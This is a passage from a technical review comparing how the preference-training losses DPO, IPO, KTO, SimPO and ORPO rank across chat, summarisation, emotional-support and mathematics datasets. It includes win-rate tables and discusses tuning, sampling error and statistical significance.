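| DPO | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| KTO | 52 | 57 | 56 | 59 |

DPO beats KTO by 10 to 12 points in every column. IPO matches or slightly beats DPO on summaries, but on dialogue it trails DPO by 18 or 19 points and is no better than its starting model. The abstract lists IPO among the "consistently top-performing" methods, which is true for summaries but not for dialogue.

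With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap between two methods is unlikely to be chance only if it reaches about 10 points. IPO's 4-point lead over DPO on TL;DR is well below that threshold, and so is KTO's 8-point lead over IPO on HH-RLHF. DPO's lead over KTO is right at the threshold, but it is the same size on two quite different datasets. IPO's deficit on dialogue is far too large to come from the sample of prompts. General Preference Optimization, a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO as special cases, also did worse on dialogue, scoring 15 points lower than on summaries with both judges.

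Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right about 70% of the time. Random mistakes would pull every win rate towards 50%, so they are more likely to hide a difference between variants than to create one. A systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, could create a false difference, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

For the rules-based setting, the study reports curves of reward and ROUGE but no win rates, so it cannot confirm either order. IPO needed more adjustment than DPO in the study. IPO's best learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the rules-based reward, 10⁻⁷ with the reward model on TL;DR and 10⁻⁶ on dialogue, while DPO's was 10⁻⁷ in all three settings.

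The study also uses a different version of DPO from the UltraFeedback rankings, an online one that collects new preferences as the model trains. Its best DPO runs on TL;DR set β to 0, which would make the standard DPO loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. β must therefore have a different role in this implementation. The results are better evidence about online preference training with a small model than about the offline losses most developers use.

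In another online experiment on summaries, the researchers who introduced online IPO compared it with online DPO. They trained a preference model on about 93,000 TL;DR pairs and used it to compare summaries of news articles that a 770-million-parameter model wrote during training. They tried five regularisation strengths for each method, then repeated the best configuration with three random seeds. Google's PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of runs. IPO therefore seems at least as good as DPO on summaries when both train online.

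Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained on TL;DR. Their main subject is tuning, so a later section covers those runs and a sweep of settings on the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

### One judge for both the labels and the results

Most comparisons use one source of preferences to label the training data and another to score the trained models. A study might train on HH-RLHF, where people chose between answers, and report scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the model's answers. If one loss then beats another, the model trained with it may have learned the preferences in the data better, or it may have learned them less well but in a way that happened to suit the benchmark.

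Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) removed this mismatch in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They treated the preferences of one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the truth, and used it both to label the training data and to score the results.

They fine-tuned Llama-3 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 example responses. For preference training, they took 120,000 different prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one.

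Sun and colleagues used 1,024 held-out LMSYS prompts to select settings and checkpoints, and another 1,024 for the final test. They also tested on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, again with the reward model as judge. A higher score therefore means that the loss did more to satisfy the preferences behind the training labels, but people may not like the answers more, because a model that exploits a quirk of the reward model also scores well.

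They also showed that an ordinary benchmark can miss changes during training. The reward model's scores rose clearly, while MT-Bench scores for the same models fluctuated with no clear trend.

The table gives win rates over the fine-tuned starting model, in percent. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with 95% confidence intervals; the 70B figures come from single runs.

| Method | 8B, LMSYS prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, LMSYS prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
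|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO and SimPO perform similarly when well tuned and that both beat KTO. At 8B, DPO and SimPO have practically equal win rates, but SimPO has a slightly higher average reward (5.533 to 5.503 on LMSYS prompts and 5.646 to 5.600 on AlpacaEval prompts), and the intervals do not overlap. At 70B, DPO is ahead on every measure. The choice of prompts would not easily explain its 5.2-point lead on AlpacaEval prompts, but each method was trained only once, so chance variation between training runs could.

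This is a much weaker result for SimPO than Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, where it clearly beat DPO. The dataset may be one reason, but Sun and colleagues also used a different judge, a different opponent and no length correction.

Other changes in the same study moved the scores more than switching from DPO to SimPO did for the 8B model. When synthetic prompts replaced the LMSYS prompts in training, DPO's win rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% on LMSYS test prompts but rose from 71.6% to 73.3% on AlpacaEval prompts. The first round of a separate DPO experiment, which apparently used the same recipe, scored 68.0% on LMSYS and 68.6% on AlpacaEval. A second round, using new responses from the improved model, raised those scores to 76.1% and 81.2%.

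KTO's deficit is large, but a low learning rate may have left it undertrained. Sun and colleagues ran KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B model. KTO's inventors recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, roughly seven to ten times higher, because the reward in KTO's loss tends to be much smaller than in DPO's. However, Spangher and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, a range that includes the recommended value, and KTO still did worse than DPO, so a low learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole deficit.

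The experiment did not include IPO or ORPO, but it tested a loss closely related to IPO. This loss keeps IPO's squared distance, but its target grows with the gap between the two responses' scores. At 8B, it won only 63.3% and 62.8% of comparisons, well below DPO. A loss that used the same score gaps with a logistic curve, as in DPO, won 69.1% and 72.8%. The squared distance therefore seems to have lowered the win rate, so it is plausible, but not shown, that IPO would also have trailed DPO on this data.

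### SimPO, DPO and answer length

SimPO's position relative to DPO is also unclear on a much smaller dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* includes a test with Argilla-7k, a set of 7,000 preference pairs from several sources, possibly including UltraFeedback. These are the win rates of Llama-3-8B after training on it:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
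| SimPO | 7.07 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 2.90 | 12.17 |
| Starting model | 3.73 | 10.19 |

On the same answers, SimPO beats DPO by 4 points with the length correction and loses by 6 without it. Each method also beats the starting model on one measure and falls below it on the other. This is probably because DPO made the answers longer and SimPO made them shorter.

The paper also compares DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Their length-controlled win rates are effectively tied, at 2.38 for DPO and 2.28 for SimPO, so SimPO's advantage does not extend to every base model even on UltraFeedback. Neither result is strong evidence, because both methods were baselines for a new method in this paper and win rates this low mean all the models are weak.

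### Emotional-support conversations

The only one of these studies that includes all five methods uses a very specialised dataset. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach models which kind of support to offer at each point in a conversation, such as validating the other person's feelings or helping them make a plan. They built their dataset, ESC-Pro, from 100 existing dialogues.

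To expand these, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a conversation and concentrates on those that score well. The AI model GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides of the dialogue, proposed strategies and scored the replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy. The strategy score counted seven times as much as each of the others. A high-scoring reply became the chosen response, and low-scoring alternatives at the same turn became rejected ones. This produced 423 dialogues with 3,113 preferred and 8,157 rejected replies. When human raters compared 100 pairs, they preferred the chosen reply's strategy 61% of the time and the rejected reply's 15% of the time. The rest were ties.

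Zhao, Sui and colleagues trained three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. Their main measure is the model's macro F1 score for picking the right strategy out of eight. For each strategy, F1 combines the share of the model's choices of that strategy that are right and the share of occasions for it that the model catches. Macro F1 gives all eight strategies equal weight, however rare they are.

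| Method | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Gemma, full | Gemma, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 29.1 | 33.4 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 35.0 |
| DPO | 33.1 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| IPO | 35.5 | 33.0 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| KTO | 32.6 | 32.8 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 39.7 | 35.9 |
| ORPO | 30.5 | 31.5 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 | 32.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.3 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 31.4 |

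DPO and KTO each rank first in two columns, and IPO and SimPO in one each. DPO is the safest choice because it never ranks below second. KTO beats ORPO in all six columns. Under full fine-tuning, SimPO scores below supervised fine-tuning with Llama and Gemma, and IPO does with Gemma, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that every variant outperforms supervised fine-tuning.

DPO's lead looks less secure on the weighted F1 score, which gives common strategies more influence. It comes first in four of the six columns, but it is fourth with Gemma under full fine-tuning and last with Qwen, and KTO comes first in both.

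The closest earlier setup on UltraFeedback is Llama-3-Instruct, which also started from a chat model and where the order on AlpacaEval 2 was SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO. Under LoRA, the Kendall's tau between the macro F1 rankings and that order is 0.8 for Llama, 0.8 for Qwen and 0.2 for Gemma. Under full fine-tuning, it is 0 for Llama, 0.2 for Qwen and −0.4 for Gemma.

That spread comes from a single dataset and a single measure. For the same base model, the full and LoRA rankings have a tau of only 0.2 to 0.4, so changing how many weights are trained reorders the methods substantially. The measure also changed from a judge's overall preference to accuracy in choosing a strategy, and on UltraFeedback, changing the benchmarks alone reversed most of the order. The ESC-Pro results therefore show that the chat ranking predicts the ranking on this task poorly, but they don't show that the training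 data is the reason.

The comparison also somewhat favors DPO, because Zhao, Sui and colleagues kept the general training settings they had used for DPO, including the learning rate, and adjusted only the parameters specific to each loss, such as β. KTO still had strong results with Gemma. KTO's training data also differed slightly, because they removed duplicate replies after splitting the pairs, whereas training with a pairwise loss can use the same chosen reply several times. The tables have no error bars, and with only 423 dialogues, gaps of a point or less probably mean little.

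### KTO's and ORPO's original tests

The main evidence for KTO over DPO on other data comes from KTO's inventors. They trained Pythia and Llama models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on a combination of Anthropic's dialogue preferences, OpenAssistant (assistant conversations) and SHP (drawn from Reddit). GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

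After an SFT stage, KTO was competitive with DPO at all model sizes. Without SFT, KTO was significantly better than DPO for Llama at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, while the two showed no significant difference for Pythia. DPO without SFT tends to produce rambling answers, and these grew much longer. KTO therefore had its largest advantage in a setting where developers would not normally use DPO.

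The KTO paper also reports results for Mistral-7B trained on OpenAssistant alone. KTO won 65.2% of comparisons with the example answers, and DPO won 60.0%. The 90% confidence interval on each figure is nearly ±4 points, so the 5.2-point gap is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. With only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, KTO still won 63.1%.

The choice of judge may explain KTO's lead better than tuning does. KTO's inventors asked GPT-4 to consider conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, which would count against a method that produces long answers. Spangher and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, who found the opposite order, used reward models that had no such instruction. Tuning in KTO's favor is not an obvious explanation, since its inventors normally ran it with DPO's default learning rate, which is lower than the one they recommend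 for KTO.

ORPO's inventors made the closest thing to a direct test of this section's question. They trained the same three small OPT models with DPO and ORPO on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and scored each pair of models with a reward model trained on the same dataset. As in Sun and colleagues' design, the judge matched the training data. These are ORPO's win rates against DPO, in percent:

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
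|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 |

On both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, DPO beats ORPO at the smallest model size, roughly ties it at the middle size, and loses to it at the largest. The dataset affects the size of the gap much more than which method wins. At 1.3 billion parameters, ORPO's win rate against DPO is 13 percentage points higher on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback.

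ORPO also had some advantage in training because it ran for up to ten passes over the data, while DPO ran for up to three after its SFT stage, although the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was kept for both. The OPT models are far smaller and weaker than those in the UltraFeedback rankings, so a reversal at 1.3 billion parameters may not carry over to those larger models.

### The order of each pair of methods

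Five methods make ten pairs. The table compares each pair's order in Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results with its order on the datasets in this section. The ESC-Pro counts use macro F1 and cover its six combinations of model and training method. These combinations share the same data, so they are not six independent tests. Four of the ten pairs appear only in the ESC-Pro results, so these studies offer no evidence on those pairs from general dialogue or summarisation.

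| Pair | After UltraFeedback training | After training on other data | Does the order recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and KTO | DPO ahead | DPO ahead on TL;DR, HH-RLHF, LMSYS prompts and 4 of 6 on ESC-Pro; KTO ahead on OpenAssistant | Usually |
| DPO and ORPO | DPO ahead | DPO ahead in 6 of 6 on ESC-Pro; on HH-RLHF, DPO ahead with the smallest model and ORPO with the largest | Partly; reverses with model size |
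| DPO and IPO | DPO ahead | DPO ahead on HH-RLHF and 5 of 6 on ESC-Pro; IPO level or ahead on TL;DR | On dialogue, but not on summaries |
| SimPO and DPO | SimPO ahead | Nearly level on LMSYS prompts at 8B, DPO ahead at 70B; DPO ahead in 5 of 6 on ESC-Pro; depends on length control on Argilla-7k | No; often level or reversed |
| SimPO and KTO | SimPO ahead | SimPO ahead on LMSYS prompts; KTO ahead in 4 of 6 on ESC-Pro | On LMSYS prompts only |
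| IPO and KTO | Depends on the starting model | IPO ahead on TL;DR; KTO ahead on HH-RLHF and 4 of 6 on ESC-Pro | No fixed order; reverses between datasets |
| SimPO and IPO | SimPO ahead | 3 each on ESC-Pro: IPO with full fine-tuning, SimPO with LoRA | Tested only on ESC-Pro |
| SimPO and ORPO | SimPO ahead | SimPO ahead in 4 of 6 on ESC-Pro | Tested only on ESC-Pro |
| IPO and ORPO | Depends on the starting model | IPO ahead in 5 of 6 on ESC-Pro | Tested only on ESC-Pro |
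| KTO and ORPO | Depends on the starting model | KTO ahead in 6 of 6 on ESC-Pro | Tested only on ESC-Pro |

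## Does the order survive on mathematics data and at other model sizes?

The order from chat benchmarks does not reliably hold on mathematics data, and the mathematics studies disagree. DPO finishes first in one study and below KTO in another, and the largest study did not show that any variant beats DPO. That study also reports that SimPO goes from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, but this result depends on how the test was scored.

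### Corrupted digits

In mathematics, developers can build preference pairs without a judge because answers can be checked. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split the worked solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into steps, with an average of 4.6 per solution. The prompt in each pair is the question plus the steps so far. The chosen response is the next correct step, and the rejected response is the same step with every digit replaced by a random one. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" became "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". They drew new digits if the result matched the correct step, and left out steps without digits.

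The two responses in such a pair have the same wording and length, so a model cannot learn from them to prefer long or polished answers, as it can from UltraFeedback.

Lahlou and colleagues first fine-tuned the pretrained model Falcon2-11B on the correct steps, then trained it on the corrupted pairs with four different losses. They used LoRA adapters throughout. These are the accuracies on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems:

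| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |
| KTO | 54.59 |
| SFT model | 55.43 |
| Pretrained model | 54.66 |

This order almost matches the one for the same four methods on AlpacaEval 2 when Llama-3 models were trained on UltraFeedback, with only KTO and ORPO swapped. However, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and DPO's lead over KTO is the only gap between two losses that is clearly too large to be explained by the sampling of test questions.

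The tuning also makes the lower places in the ranking hard to interpret. Lahlou and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the test problems, which inflates the scores. For IPO and KTO, they searched over β but kept DPO's best learning rate. For ORPO, they tried three learning rates, and the best was 10⁻⁸, 800 times lower than DPO's. That model solved 731 test problems, exactly as many as the SFT model. ORPO had probably changed the model very little at that setting, so its third place reflects the SFT model's performance.

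### Twenty losses on one small model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 240 training runs in a single codebase called OXRL. All the runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. Li built preference pairs from the models' answers to GSM8K's training problems, presumably by matching correct answers with wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions was one of the methods compared, not a preliminary stage.

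At 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained DPO and 19 other losses with five random seeds each. The starting model scored 31.2% on the test problems. These are the results for the five methods in the UltraFeedback rankings:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
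| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which accepts a false alarm in one of every 20 tests of equally good losses. Li tested each of the 19 other losses against DPO. If all 20 losses were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%.

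The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at most 5%. With 19 tests, the threshold is 0.05/19, or 0.0026. SimPO is significantly worse than DPO at this threshold. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 would be significant in a single test but is five times the corrected threshold.

ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO is not statistically significant because there are only five runs of each loss and DPO's scores vary so much between runs. The standard error of the gap is 1.05 points, and ORPO would have needed a lead of more than 6 points to reach significance. The significance threshold also depends on the number of tests. If Li had compared only IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO with DPO, the threshold would have been 0.0125, and ORPO would have missed it very narrowly.

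### No proven winner is not a tie

Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. The sweep supports only the weaker conclusion that it did not show any variant to be better than DPO. To show that the losses are equal, Li would have needed to rule out differences large enough to matter, and five runs per loss are too few for that. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points.

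Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That cannot be right, because a difference four times as large was not statistically significant. Li also estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, but the means for ORPO, IPO, KTO and DPO alone span 4.1 points.

The sweep provides some evidence that the losses are not all equal. If they were, about one of the 19 p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance, but four do. ORPO and a variant called DPOP scored higher than DPO, and SimPO and another variant, AlphaPO, scored lower. ORPO is a reasonable but unproven choice for this model and task.

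Even these p-values may be unreliable because of a bug that Li found after most of the runs. The random seed was never passed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value on all five seeds. Li's evaluation involves no randomness, so identical runs should produce identical test scores, yet all 20 losses have a standard deviation above zero. Li does not resolve this contradiction, so it is unclear how many independent runs each average includes.

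After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT and four of the preference losses, but not ORPO, at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The order stayed the same, with SFT first (54.4), followed by IPO (52.2), KTO (51.2), DPO (49.1) and SimPO (38.7).

### SimPO's β

SimPO's very low score is probably due in large part to its settings. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but the appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. Li's values match the defaults in Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, a training tool that supports SimPO but uses the same default β for other losses. PyTorch's version of SimPO sets β to 2.0 by default.

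The difference matters because β helps set the gap required to reach SimPO's target. Let d be the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's. The model reaches the target when βd equals γ. With Li's settings, d must reach 5, which makes a typical token of the chosen response about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the values Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base, d must reach only 0.5, a ratio of about 1.6.

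The loss therefore gives pairs that the model has already learned almost as much weight as pairs it hasn't. Its gradient weights each pair by σ(γ − βd). As d rises from 0 to 1, this weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with β = 2 and γ = 1, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's settings. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the model drifts. The low β makes the gradient smaller overall, but the optimizer, AdamW, rescales its updates and largely cancels that effect.

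Li did not run SimPO with a β in the recommended range, so it is unknown how much β = 0.1 hurt its performance. The result is evidence against SimPO on mathematics data only at that setting.

### Agreement between the two GSM8K studies

Lahlou and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training problems and tested on its test problems, as did Li, but their rankings of the four methods they share differ. The order was DPO, IPO, ORPO, KTO for Lahlou and colleagues on Falcon2-11B, and ORPO, IPO, KTO, DPO in Li's sweep at 1.5 billion parameters.

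| Pair | Ahead on Falcon2-11B | Ahead on Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | DPO | IPO | No |
| DPO and ORPO | DPO | ORPO | No |
| DPO and KTO | DPO | KTO | No |
| IPO and ORPO | IPO | ORPO | No |
| IPO and KTO | IPO | IPO | Yes |
| ORPO and KTO | ORPO | ORPO | Yes |

Two of the six pairs of methods keep their order and four reverse, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. Three of the four reversals come from DPO moving from first place to last.

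A negative tau sounds like systematic disagreement, but 9 of the 24 possible orders of four methods would give a tau this low or lower. Several of the gaps behind it are also small. The safest reading is that neither ranking predicts the other, and there are many possible reasons besides the preference pairs:

| | Falcon2-11B study | Qwen 2.5-1.5B sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained model, then SFT on GSM8K | Released instruct model |
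| Weights trained | LoRA adapters | All |
| Preference pairs | Single steps, with random digits in the rejected one | The model's own answers |
| Tuning | Separate search for each loss, on the test problems | Fixed settings |
| Learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁸ for ORPO) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Scores behind each result | 1 | 5 |
| Worked examples in the test prompt | 5 | 8 |

GSM8K scores are also available for models trained on UltraFeedback, so we can compare training data on the same test. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base setup, these four methods finished in the order ORPO, KTO, DPO, IPO. This ranking has a tau of 0.33 with the Qwen ranking and −0.33 with the Falcon ranking. The rankings from the two studies that trained on mathematics data therefore match each other no better than they match this one from UltraFeedback.

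A third study of reasoning data puts KTO ahead of DPO. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect actions for mathematics, coding and logic problems, using known solutions to decide which actions were correct. They added 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, so this is not a clean test of new data. Starting from their own SFT model, based on Mistral-7B, they measured these averages over 12 tests, most of them in mathematics and coding:

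| Model | Average of 12 tests | Average of 5 single-turn mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| SFT model | 46.5 | 54.2 |

DPO lowered the score on 8 of the 12 tests. The largest fall was on LeetCode programming problems, from 20.0 to 8.3. With a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO training failed altogether, while KTO raised the average score from 57.1 to 58.4.

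DPO usually beat KTO on dialogue and summaries, but that order does not hold consistently on reasoning data. DPO leads by 4.3 points on Falcon2-11B, KTO leads by 4.3 on Yuan and colleagues' average, and the two are nearly tied in Li's sweep. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen models on mathematics, but those runs are mainly about tuning, which the next section covers.

### SimPO's rise at 7 billion parameters

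Li found that the ranking changes with model size. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The first four columns use strict scoring, the paper's main measure, and the last uses flexible scoring.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 | 83.09 |
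| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 | – |

With strict scoring, SimPO goes from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, and SFT goes from first to last. Li calls this a complete reversal, although one pair, IPO and KTO, keeps its order.

Strict and flexible scoring differ in how they find the model's final answer. XTuner, a library for training language models, includes a GSM8K grader whose strict mode accepts only a number that follows four hash marks, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. Its flexible mode takes the last number in the response. Li used a different grader with the same two modes.

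With flexible scoring, SimPO ranks last among the four preference losses at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Between the two sizes, the ranking of these losses mostly reverses with strict scoring (tau = −0.67) and mostly holds with flexible scoring (tau = 0.33).

Neither scoring rule is clearly right. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score is higher than its flexible score by 64 problems, so on at least that many the model must have given the right answer in the required format and then written another number after it. Strict scoring credits those answers, which seems fair, but it marks down the other methods for correct answers in the wrong format. If each method gets the better of its two scores, SimPO has 85.82 and DPO has 84.99, a difference of 11 problems out of 1,319. SimPO probably catches up with DPO on the larger model, but there is little evidence that it overtakes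 it.

Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal and suggests that training without a reference model helps a large model learn the format. That is possible, but SimPO was the only one of the four losses without a reference model, and the losses also differ in other ways.

The 3-billion-parameter results show how much format can distort the strict scores. The starting model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible. In the original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible one to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO also lowered the flexible score, to 42.9% and 40.6%. All three methods made the model much worse at GSM8K by the flexible measure, so these results are weak evidence about which loss teaches mathematics best.

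### Size, adapters and single runs

Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently from the smaller ones. The main comparison updates all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters but trains only LoRA adapters at 7 billion, because full training did not fit on the available hardware. The reversal could therefore come from the adapters, the size or both.

To separate the effect of model size from that of adapters, Li repeated three of the methods at 3 billion parameters with adapters. SFT scored 18.04, DPO 16.00 and SimPO 6.90. These scores are close to those from full training, so Li concludes that size caused the reversal. However, Li did no full-training runs at 7 billion parameters and concedes that the two causes cannot be fully separated without them. The lack of an adapter effect at 3 billion parameters is also weak evidence, because most answers at that size fail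 on format.

Two of the adapter scores, SFT's 18.04 and SimPO's 6.90, are also suspicious because they are identical to the scores from the original full-training runs. Separately trained models would be unlikely to match exactly.

Training times suggest that something else may have changed. With adapters, a run took 12 to 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters but at least 330 minutes at 7 billion. A model little more than twice the size should not need over 25 times as long for the same amount of training. The larger models may have trained for more steps, but the paper does not explain the difference.

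The seed bug is most damaging at 7 billion parameters, because Li repeated some smaller runs after fixing it but none at this size. Each 7-billion score is therefore effectively a single run. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points there with strict scoring, but two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters that differed only in their seed scored 16.45 and 12.43, a difference of 4.02 points.

The order of the other three losses also changes with size. Under every scoring rule, DPO trails IPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters but leads both at 7 billion. The order at 7 billion is DPO, IPO, KTO, the same as on Falcon2-11B, another larger model trained with adapters. So size or adapters might explain part of the disagreement between the two GSM8K studies, although two orderings of three methods would match by chance one time in six.

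### From GSM8K to harder mathematics

Li also tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, without any further training. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 58.00 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 |
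| Gap between best and worst | 19.33 | 0.54 |

The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH. SimPO rises from fifth to second, but this change is uninformative because each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole gap. SimPO and the online method account for much of the gap on GSM8K, where DPO and KTO are only 2.1 points apart.

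On three tests of science questions and common sense, the averages for SFT, SGRPO and the four preference losses are all within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation is that brief training on grade-school problems, whatever the loss, changed little beyond how the models answer such problems. The paper gives no MATH score for the starting model, so readers can't tell whether any method improved on it. Li also never trained on MATH, so the small gap does not show how the losses would rank if the preference data contained harder mathematics.

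## How much of the difference is tuning or chance?

Tuning accounts for much of the difference, at least on UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched widely for good settings for DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, in a setup close to Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base experiment. The best and worst of the four methods were 1.4 points apart on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.8 points in Meng and colleagues' results. A different set of test questions could easily reorder methods that close together. A larger gap remains between losses that compare the two responses in a pair and losses that score each response alone, but only in some setups.

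### Tuned methods and default baselines

Researchers who propose a new loss often try many settings for it and compare the best result with DPO at its default settings. This can put the new loss first even if the two are equally good. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticized the practice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*.

Suppose that the scores of both losses vary with their settings around the same average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run of DPO would be expected to score about that average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 24 runs of the new loss would be expected to score about 1.95 standard deviations higher, so the new loss would appear to win by 3.9 points. SimPO's lead over DPO in the Llama-3-Base setup is about that large (3.8 points), although Meng and colleagues did tune both methods. Trying five settings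 for DPO as well would cut the expected lead to 1.6 points. Some lead would remain because the best of 24 runs still tends to beat the best of five.

The false lead grows if the default suits the data badly. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023 and that people took until about that fall to find data and settings that made the method work. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback at β = 0.003, about a thirtieth of the usual 0.1.

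Some newer papers still run their baselines with default settings. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) compares a new method with DPO and keeps β at 0.1 for datasets of 100 and 1,000 examples. Other papers borrow baseline scores from earlier work. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) takes most of its comparison scores from the SimPO paper and reruns only SimPO and one other variant, with a search over learning rates. This saves a lot of computation, but scores don't transfer well between research groups, as Zhao and colleagues' much lower DPO score showed.

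### The sampling error of a win rate

Chance can also create a ranking. A win rate is a proportion, so if a model wins a share p of n comparisons, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, that gives these errors, in percentage points:

| Test prompts | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed between two separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 6.2 |
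| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |

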